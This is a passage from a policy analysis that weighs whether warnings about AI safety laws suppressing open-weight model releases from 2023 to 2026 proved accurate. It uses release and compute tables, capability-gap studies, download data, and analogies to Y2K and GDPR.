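None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers of open models would therefore have to follow the federal rules and any stricter ones in California or New York.

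### What the Sanders and Casar bill would mean

A ban on superintelligent AI would apply to open and closed systems alike, and few people would want such a system to be freely downloadable. The list of precursor traits matters more for today's open models. Reason argues that the list would make some current AI illegal. If so, the bill would bar open developers from building certain models, whether or not they planned to publish the weights.

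The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause would affect developers of the most advanced models, most of which are closed. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would leave much more room for open releases because it would restrict how companies do research.

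### The warning that the SAFE draft would kill open models

In December Jacob Robinson warned that the SAFE draft would kill open-weight models. That is overstated for open models in general, because the sponsors describe the bill as safety requirements for frontier AI, and the great majority of open models are well below the frontier. A university's small Welsh translation model, for example, should not need the commerce secretary's permission unless the bill defines "frontier" very loosely.

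The warning is much more plausible for the most capable open models. The secretary could block a release, and the liability clause might discourage developers from publishing a model even if officials had no objection, especially developers with a good commercial reason to keep their weights private. The draft could therefore end some frontier releases without banning open weights, and the developers might never say that the law was the reason.

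None of the sponsors mentioned open weights in their statements when they released the outline on 19 November. Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, which open developers can do. Jacobs described the emergency power as targeted at serious and immediate danger. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders.

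That invitation is worth taking seriously because such objections have worked before. Slater argues that safety proposals too often assume a single company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. In recent California debates, open-source developers showed where this assumption was wrong and won changes that kept the safety goals. He adds that making such objections takes technical and legal expertise that many open projects lack. The most useful changes to the SAFE draft would be to state clearly who is responsible for modified copies and to limit the shutdown power to copies the developer controls, neither of which would weaken the tests before release.

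### Verdict: premature

As of early December 2026, no federal law prevented developers from publishing model weights. The government's strongest action of the year was against closed models, and its testing framework did not cover open ones. The fears in July of a federal ban were therefore premature, but they had some basis, because officials were reportedly considering restrictions and the bills that followed would give the government power over releases.

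The July letter may have helped protect open models, but a verdict of "deflected" would require a draft order that officials dropped or narrowed, and reports that they were weighing a ban are not enough. The administration had other reasons to hesitate, including that a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies that use Chinese models.

The 2023 warnings about licensing look more accurate than they did a year ago. Howard was wrong about the timing, but a senator has now introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before an advanced model's release. The bill is still far from becoming law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Schiff and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs in the next one, which the Democrats will control. Robinson's warning concerns a discussion draft whose sponsors are still asking for changes,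 so it is too early to give the warning any of the five verdicts.

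## What happened to open releases from 2023 to 2026

Developers kept publishing weights throughout these disputes. The best open models of December 2026 are far more capable than any model, open or closed, that existed when Howard wrote his 2023 essay on licensing. In 2023 the leading publishers of open models were Meta in the United States and Mistral in France. By 2026 most were Chinese, and Meta had launched a flagship model without releasing its weights.

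### The leading releases

The licence column mostly follows Epoch AI's classes. "Restricted" means the licence limits how people may use the model, as Meta's licences do. The last rows have no class because Epoch AI's list predates most of those releases. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the number of active parameters is in brackets.

| Weights published | Model | Developer and country | Parameters | Licence |
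|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 70B | Meta, US | 70 billion | Restricted |
| September 2023 | Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | 180 billion | Restricted |
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral, France | 47 billion (13 billion) | Unrestricted |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, US | 405 billion | Restricted |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion (37 billion) | Restricted |
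| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 671 billion (37 billion) | Unrestricted |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta, US | 400 billion (17 billion) | Restricted |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, China | 235 billion (22 billion) | Unrestricted |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Restricted |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 117 billion (5 billion) | Unrestricted |
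| August 2025 | Grok 2 | xAI, US | About 270 billion | Restricted |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | 675 billion (41 billion) | Unrestricted |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI, China | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Unrestricted |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | Unrestricted |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | About 500 billion, as announced | – |
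| By July 2026 | Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 975 billion (41 billion) | – |
| July and November 2026 | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion (K3) | – |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon, US | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | – |

Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). American companies have partly filled the gap Meta left, with gpt-oss, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling, Ergo and Beam. Nvidia, which gains when people run open models on its chips, is rapidly expanding its Nemotron family, according to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026).

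Few of these models are open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Disclosure used to be more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calculated that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Safety rules are unlikely to have caused the decline, because most of them call for more disclosure.

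### Which open models have passed the thresholds

At least two open models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. None is known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53 and in the earlier US reporting rule.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% | 38% |
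| Grok 2 | About 3 × 10^25 | 300% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% | 9.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% | 5.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% | 4.9% |

The first row is Meta's own figure, and the rest are Epoch AI's estimates. The estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is too close to the EU threshold to tell whether the model is above or below it.

Kimi K3 has probably crossed the EU line. Suppose it uses 100 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters on each token. It would then reach 10^25 FLOP after

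10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

or about 17 trillion, and developers of recent large models have commonly used between 15 and 40 trillion. To reach 10^26 it would need about 167 trillion. Amazon's Ergo, with 55 billion active parameters, would cross the lines at about 30 trillion and 300 trillion tokens. These sums leave out reinforcement learning, which SB 53 counts, but that would have to be several times the size of the original training run to take either model past 10^26.

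The EU's top-tier rules are close to their first real test with an open model. Llama 3.1 405B and probably Grok 2 have until August 2027 to comply, but a new model such as Kimi K3 would get no grace period. The duties that California's SB 53 places on frontier developers have probably not yet applied to any open release. Even GPT-5, a closed model, used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, which is below SB 53's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's closed Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26, so xAI could put an open model over the threshold without any new training by publishing Grok 4's weights, as it did with Grok 2's.

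### How far open models trail closed ones

On most measures, open models have stayed three to seven months behind closed ones, and the gap was wider in 2023. If safety rules had held open developers back, the gap should have grown. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* compared models on four benchmarks, setting the best result of each era to 100. Llama 2 70B averaged 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

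Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The average lag would be six months if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI's earlier study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so the gap may have widened slightly. The true gap may be larger than these figures, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and because closed companies don't always release their best models.

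Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open release he counted back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score:

| Open model | Lag on the day its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
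| Ergo | 175 days |

These lags show no steady trend. Each lag also grows after release, until a better open model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open model, was 177.

How open models compare with closed ones depends on the index. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the programmer Simon Willison reported that it was ahead of every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's main index. On the index Raschka used, it only matched the older Claude Fable 5.1.

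Cyber skills matter most to the argument for restrictions, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured them directly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested them on simulated networks. One network test was a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

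Later tests gave broadly similar results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models at offensive cyber tasks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index to estimate GLM-5.3's lag at six to seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has "broadly held" while open models have become much more capable. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

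A stable gap is evidence against the broadest warnings, which predicted that open development would stop. It is weaker evidence about the effect on American developers, because Chinese companies released the leading open models. Rules could have slowed American open releases without changing the overall gap. Ergo's longer lag is consistent with that explanation, but it is equally consistent with the strongest American companies preferring to sell access to their best models.

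### Who makes the models that people use

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025.

| Developer's region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
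| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads. Chinese models were the starting point for 70% of new fine-tuned versions in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Chinese models' share of open-model use also rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

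The share of new fine-tuned versions based on European models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026. The timing makes it hard to attribute this drop to the AI Act, because most of the Act's duties for models began only in August 2025. The starting share was also very high because of two popular early models from Mistral, and American and Chinese companies then released many more.

Longpre and colleagues covered every kind of model on Hugging Face, including image generators and small classifiers. The site hosted more than two million models by 2025, but fewer than half had been downloaded at least 200 times. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, China accounted for 17.1% of downloads and the United States for 15.8%. Unaffiliated individuals accounted for 33.8%, mostly for adapted or compressed versions of other people's models. The Decoder's *China wins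 the open model race* gives 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States in 2025. China leads in both counts, but the shares depend heavily on how analysts filter the downloads and whether they credit an adapted model to the original developer.

Downloads are a poor guide to use. A company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while automated software can fetch the same file every few minutes. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that predates ChatGPT, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to news.baeke.info (2026). That is more than Lambert and Brand's total for all the Chinese language models. No model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. OpenRouter measures actual use, but Longpre and colleagues distrust it because it has a limited range of users and favours models that are hard to get elsewhere.

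These counts rule out a collapse in open releases, but a few large companies may still have held back a few important models. The counts also don't show how many models developers would have published under different laws.

### Models that developers held back

The clearest evidence of a chilling effect would be a developer closing a model and blaming a safety law. The table lists the best-known cases since 2023 in which a developer withheld, delayed or withdrew a model it might have left open.

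| Date | Model | What happened | Reason given | Type of reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Voicebox, a speech model (Meta) | Meta described it but did not publish it | Risk of misuse | Safety |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 34B (Meta) | Meta published the other sizes without it | Too little time for safety testing | Safety |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Mistral sold access only | No legal reason known | Probably competition |
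| April 2024 | WizardLM-2 (Microsoft) | Microsoft withdrew it soon after release | Staff had missed a required toxicity test | Safety |
| June 2024 | The largest ESM3 (EvolutionaryScale) | The company published only the smallest version | Not tied to any rule | Probably safety and competition |
| From July 2024 | Multimodal Llama models (Meta) | Meta's licences excluded the EU | European regulation | Law, mainly data protection |
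| November 2024 | Hunyuan-Large (Tencent) | Tencent's licence excluded the EU | None known | Unclear |
| From April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Meta announced it, then postponed it | Disappointing results, in press reports | Cost and quality |
| July 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | OpenAI delayed it until August | More safety tests | Safety |
| September 2025 | VibeVoice, a speech model (Microsoft) | Microsoft took down its code | People had misused it | Safety |
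| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | Alibaba offered only an API | None known | Probably competition |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark (Meta) | Meta offered it without weights | See below | Mostly competition and cost |

Meta's European exclusions are the only case with a stated legal reason, and the evidence points to data protection law. Developers more often cited their own safety judgement. When OpenAI delayed gpt-oss, Altman said the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Microsoft could not take back the two models it withdrew, because people had already copied them and kept sharing them.

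Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI speculatively estimates was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At that scale, the model would face the EU's top-tier duties whether Alibaba published the weights or offered it to Europeans through an API. The Act therefore gave Alibaba little reason to prefer an API unless it doubted that an open version could meet the safety requirements. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, and keeping its best model on its own servers brings in revenue.

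The list is probably incomplete, because companies seldom announce such decisions.

### Why Meta changed its policy

Meta's change of policy matters more than the other cases because Llama had been the main example people gave to argue that a large American company could afford to give away its best models. In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that publishing models cost Meta little revenue because it made its money from advertising and did not sell access to them. Meta would also depend less on a platform controlled by a rival if outside developers built on Llama. But he had said in an interview that April that Meta would stop if a model's abilities changed so much that publishing it would be irresponsible.

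Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers. Meta had also announced a much larger version, Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the figure Meta gave for the Llama 4 data as a whole, its training took

6 × (2.88 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

which would have made it the largest open model by training compute. Press reports said that Meta postponed it because engineers could not improve it enough. That summer Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory.

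On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The same day he gave investors two more reasons, both unrelated to safety: some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and publishing them might mainly help competitors. He also said Meta's thinking had not changed much, since it had never published everything. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, and Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API.

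By then Meta was benefiting less from releasing open models. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of new fine-tuned versions peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37.4% to zero within a year. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* says that "2025 saw the end of Llama". Publishing weights to create a standard makes less sense when developers have moved to Qwen.

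Competition and cost therefore explain the change best. The safety concern may be sincere, and it matches what Zuckerberg had said in 2024, but it is also the reason that makes the company look best. He did not cite the law that day. It could still have played a part, because Meta had just refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and the Act's full obligations would have applied to a new open model as large as Behemoth from August 2025. But nearly all of those obligations would also have applied to a closed model of that size, so Meta could not have escaped the Act by keeping the weights private.

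### Why most open models now come from China

Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to publish weights. US export controls limit how many advanced chips they can buy, so they struggle to serve many users while also training their next models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* argues that if Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, other companies can run it on their own computers, so it could spread far beyond Moonshot's data centres.

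Webster (2026) adds in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that start-ups saw how much attention DeepSeek's open release got, and hope similar attention will help them attract investors and staff. Alibaba may win cloud customers among people who already use Qwen. Low prices help too. AISI estimated that a long cyber test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro at the developer's advertised price, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, although the Claude models were more capable.

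The Chinese government also benefits. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that open models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots. Webster thinks officials also value the goodwill that widely used Chinese technology brings, and the pressure free models put on expensive American ones.

In a speech on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as a final decision in favour of open weights, but Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and controllability and for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models. Webster thinks Beijing wants both open models and control over them, and has not decided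 how to balance the two.

Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it presumably judged the risks of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that it will act once open models help dissidents, as observers often suggest. The strongest models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. When he wrote in August, the best Chinese models were still well behind American ones at offensive cyber tasks. Since then, Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a closed model from June, and criminals can use it against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones.

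Chinese developers may also close their models without a government order. Alibaba has offered Qwen3-Max and the later Qwen3.6 Plus only through an API, and Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October before publishing its weights on 4 November. A company with enough chips to serve its own customers would have less reason to publish its weights, so looser US export controls could reduce the supply of open models.

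## How to tell a warning that worked from a false alarm

Open releases continued through every dispute over these rules. The rules may never have threatened open models, or they may have threatened them until people objected and lawmakers changed the text. If lawmakers changed a rule in response to a warning, we can't observe whether the original rule would have done the predicted harm.

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction can stop itself from coming true by changing what people do. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the impoverishment Marx had predicted. Scholars call this a self-defeating prophecy. Merton is better known for its opposite, the self-fulfilling prophecy, such as a false rumour that a bank is failing, which ruins the bank by making depositors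 withdraw their money.

A small calculation shows how little continued releases reveal once lawmakers have removed a clause. Suppose someone gives even odds that a draft clause would have stopped open releases. Lawmakers delete it, and releases continue. Nobody ever had to obey the clause, so releases would have continued whether it was harmful or harmless, and the odds are still even. Now suppose the clause had become law and applied to open models. If releases would continue 95% of the time under a harmless clause and 20% of the time under a harmful one, then seeing them continue would lower the probability that the clause was harmful to

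(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

### The year 2000 computer bug

Many older programs stored years as two digits, and people feared that on 1 January 2000 computers would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs, and nothing serious went wrong. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged the spending necessary in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The Australian economist John Quiggin, a sceptic before the date, thought most of the money spent worldwide had been wasted. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he observed that supporters of the repairs could always credit them for the absence of problems.

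Countries that had done little to prepare provided better evidence. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious failures either, which the senators found "somewhat surprising". They suggested such countries had made more late repairs than outsiders realised and learned from those that started early.

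Engineers could also test for the Y2K fault directly. In early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into lifts, vehicles and other machines to fail. Tests late that year put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower, so that part of the warning was wrong regardless of any repairs.

Other parts of the Y2K warning were right. An article in Gulf Times, by someone who had worked on the repairs, describes medical software that worked perfectly for ten years, then began to misclassify patients in January 2000. It wrongly indicated that some high-risk women didn't need further tests. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin wrote that the repairs had succeeded for large organisations whose critical systems depended on dates. He still thought small businesses should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

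Italy was unprepared for the Y2K bug but escaped it anyway. Two AI rules offer a similar test, because critics asked for changes and did not get them, yet open releases continued. Biden never amended his executive order in response to the investors' letter, and California's lawmakers left out of SB 53 the sentence on modified models that business groups wanted. US officials had suggested that unprepared countries escaped the bug because they relied less on computers, which Quiggin called absurd in Italy's case. A similar explanation for why the AI rules did no harm is much stronger, since no known open model crossed the main threshold of either rule. The evidence against these warnings therefore comes mostly from the rules' texts, which did not prohibit anyone from publishing weights.

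### Testing the warnings against the drafts

Reading a draft clause is the nearest equivalent to testing the chips. The table shows whether each text contained a duty that an open developer could not meet, whether lawmakers changed it after objections and said why, and whether it would have covered any open model of the time.

| Proposal | Duty an open developer could not meet | Change after objections, and stated reason | Open models of the time it would have covered |
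|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing proposals, 2023 | Possibly, but nobody introduced a bill with the terms | No bill to change | None in 2023, but several within about a year under the senators' wording |
| Executive Order 14110 | None | No change | None known |
| EU drafts, 2022–23 | Safety duties throughout a model's life, which were very hard to meet | Yes. The final Act cites the benefits of open models | Most open foundation models, under Parliament's text |
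| SB 1047, February 2024 | Yes, if the developer could not rule out dangerous capabilities | Yes. Wiener cited open-source concerns | None known |
| SB 1047, final text | None, but liability could have deterred a release | Newsom vetoed it for other stated reasons | None known |
| SB 53 | None | No change of this kind | None known |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Possibly, for a model with dangerous capabilities | Yes. Hochul cited vagueness | None known |
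| Federal bills, 2026 | Possibly, depending on standards nobody has written | Still under discussion | Probably the most capable ones |

The EU drafts posed the most immediate threat. Parliament's version had no compute threshold, so it would have applied to Llama 2, Falcon 180B and many smaller models. The February text of SB 1047 conflicted most clearly with open weights, but no open model of 2024 was near its threshold.

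SB 1047 also has the best evidence that objections caused the changes. In May 2024 Wiener said he had met many people from the open-source community and was considering new definitions of covered and derivative models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that he had promised to change the shutdown clause and to relieve developers of liability for heavily fine-tuned copies. The bill's June versions did both. In August Wiener said he had made those changes "to accommodate the unique needs of the open source community", according to Zeff's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (2024).

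Although a sponsor looking for votes has some reason to present amendments as concessions, Wiener made his promises before the text changed, and the amendments matched them closely. He also maintained that on the shutdown clause he was only clarifying what the bill already meant, as Transformer's *Wiener* reported.

A later European warning shows how hard this evidence can be to find. In May 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* warned that a strict definition of "open source" requiring published training data would deny the EU exemption to most open-weight models and might stifle their release. Two months later, the Commission issued guidelines that did not require developers to publish training data. Nothing shows that the Commission was responding to this warning. The paper also overstated the danger, because losing the exemption means more paperwork for the developer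 but does not by itself put the model in the systemic-risk tier.

### Other causes of the same outcomes

Advocacy can explain most of the changes to SB 1047's shutdown and derivative clauses, but less of the August amendments as a whole. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from Wiener's side, attributed those amendments to talks with industry, academic and open-source groups.

It is harder to tell whether advocacy was decisive in the veto or made no difference. Andrew Ng announced "We won!" and credited Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun, Martin Casado and several investors. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng (2024) quoted Newsom's demand for evidence-based rules. But Newsom never mentioned open models in his veto message, and large closed companies and prominent Democrats had also opposed the bill. He may still have had reasons he did not state, and he later appointed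 Li to his working group.

That appointment may have had more effect on SB 53. Li helped lead the group whose recommendations went into the bill, and the bill's first version already lacked most of the clauses that had alarmed open developers in SB 1047. If lawmakers learned from the earlier campaign what to leave out, its largest success wouldn't appear in the bill's amendments. But Wiener had also learned from Newsom's veto that he needed a milder bill, so advocacy probably explains only part of SB 53's design.

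In the EU, the main alternative to advocacy as an explanation is French and German industrial policy. Both governments wanted light rules for Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which accounts for much of the final Act's leniency towards models below the top tier. But the Act waives documentation duties only for open models, and a government that just wanted to protect its companies could have asked for the same relief for every model. Engler, LAION and GitHub had all asked for special treatment of open projects, and Parliament had already exempted most other open-source components, so advocacy is a good explanation for the waiver. Mistral also published weights and gained from the waiver, so industrial policy is a plausible explanation too.

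A change of president ended the US reporting rule, so advocacy contributed to that at most by helping to decide the election, though it may also have influenced NTIA. In New York, concern for open models probably had little effect, because the objections were mainly about cost, competition and vagueness.

Competition with China makes the events of 2026 harder to interpret, because it gives officials a reason both to ban Chinese models and to leave American open developers alone. The July industry letter also made the competition argument. If that argument led officials to exempt open models from the August testing framework, the available evidence can't show whether the letter helped persuade them or they already agreed.

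### The case against the warnings and the case for them

Supporters of the bills argue that the warnings protected open models from very little and deprived the public of useful safeguards. SB 1047's threshold was far above any open model of 2024. Some critics still claimed the bill required a kill switch in every downloaded model after legislators had limited the shutdown clause to copies the developer controlled. Brookings argues that legislators changed parts of the bill to satisfy opponents who misunderstood it. If so, legislators can amend a bill in response to a false alarm.

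Brookings expected the amendments' "reasonable care" standard to mean less rigorous safety work, and thought that limiting lawsuits before any harm occurred "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. SB 53 later left out the ban on releasing dangerous models and the liability provisions. Supporters can also cite Quiggin's point that a manager who ordered unnecessary repairs risked little, while one who advised against them would have been blamed for any failure. Someone who predicts the end of open-source AI likewise loses little if it survives, and can even take credit for its survival, though the same incentives apply to people who warn of AI disasters.

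Open-source advocates answer that courts apply a law's wording, whatever its sponsor says it means. SB 1047's February text required some developers to make sure that users could not remove safeguards, which no publisher of weights can do. The high compute threshold would not have protected open developers for long, because models could also qualify on benchmark performance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trained with about a tenth of the threshold compute, would very probably have qualified that way in 2026. Its developer would then have had to rule out dangerous capabilities or meet the impossible safeguard requirement. On this view, the lack of affected models in 2024 shows only that the critics objected in time.

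Many critics of the bill thought the amendments had not gone far enough. A letter of 19 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the bill's new flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems". From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* exaggerated, claiming that the original bill would have led to researchers being arrested for publishing open models. But the bill's criminal penalty was for knowingly false certificates.

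The open-source advocates are right about the February text, but the bill's supporters are right about the final one. An amendment does not prove that the old clause was dangerous, but here the old clauses themselves show the conflict with open-source release. The supporters are also right that the changes weakened the bill, though open-source advocates were not responsible for all of them. Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, asked for the limit on lawsuits brought before any harm has occurred.

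### How researchers measured GDPR's effect on apps

Economists have tried to measure this kind of loss from GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

About 100,000 apps left the app store each quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, 1.4 million apps left, roughly 1.1 million more than usual.

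They then looked for apps that never appeared. A simple count of new apps would have been misleading, because the researchers often found an app months after its launch and so had less time to find the latest ones. They therefore compared groups of apps at the same age, using a model of the form

ln(number of new apps) = age effect + b × (1 if launched after GDPR, otherwise 0) + error

The estimate of b was −0.639, which means the number of new apps fell by 47.2% (e^−0.639 ≈ 0.528). The later groups' share of all app use fell by almost as much, 45.3%, so the missing apps would probably have been about as popular as the ones that appeared. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one.

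A critique published by the University of Oxford (2022) offered another explanation for the disappearances. Google had started deleting outdated apps, and more than a month before GDPR took effect, its store lost over 116,000 apps in a single day. The number of apps in Apple's store stayed almost constant that spring. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policies, but thought the relevant ones came too early or too late to explain the drop.

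The critique seriously weakens the finding about disappearances. The finding about new apps is stronger, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up had no effect. But even that result has no proper control group, because Janßen and colleagues could not find a region whose developers GDPR had not affected. A slowdown in the app market for other reasons could have caused part of the drop.

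### What researchers have measured for AI law

No study has yet estimated how many open models developers would have published without an AI safety law. The closest is *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), which searched the descriptions of more than 4.2 million models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found 1,394 (0.033%) that referred to the EU AI Act. Most of these stated that the item complied or that users were responsible for complying, and nine claimed that the Act did not apply.

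The low number suggests that most people who publish models are not thinking much about the Act, or at least not writing about it. It can't show whether the Act prevented releases, because a model that nobody uploaded has no description to search.

Only one developer is known to have given the AI Act as a reason for withdrawing an open model. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image models from 2022, announced that it had deprecated them to tidy up its range and "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. It did not name a particular requirement. This is a small instance of a warning that came true, but it is weak support for the larger predictions because both models were old and the owner also had an ordinary business reason.

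*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) identifies legal concerns as one reason organisations abandon AI systems or avoid certain regions, but does not estimate how many open releases those concerns have prevented. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) is closer in design to the GDPR study. It tracks how often developers copied GitHub projects each week around four US chip-policy decisions, and compares projects related to language models with others. A similar comparison could work for a safety law if researchers counted new models instead of copied projects.

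The main obstacle is the small number of models these laws cover. About 200,000 new apps a quarter entered Google's store before GDPR, so a fall by half was easy to see. Suppose instead that developers would normally publish four open models a year above a compute threshold, and a law cut that to two. With no law at all, chance would produce two or fewer in about a quarter of years:

e^−4 × (1 + 4 + 8) ≈ 0.24

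After four years, researchers would find 8 models instead of the expected 16, and chance alone would produce a number that low only about 2% of the time. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, so even a drop by half might not be clear from release counts until 2030.

Researchers could look for two early signs. If developers are avoiding the EU's top tier, an unusual number of models should have training compute just below its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may fit that pattern, but one model is too few to tell. Researchers could also ask developers in confidence whether they had held back a finished model and why, as Janßen and colleagues did with app developers.
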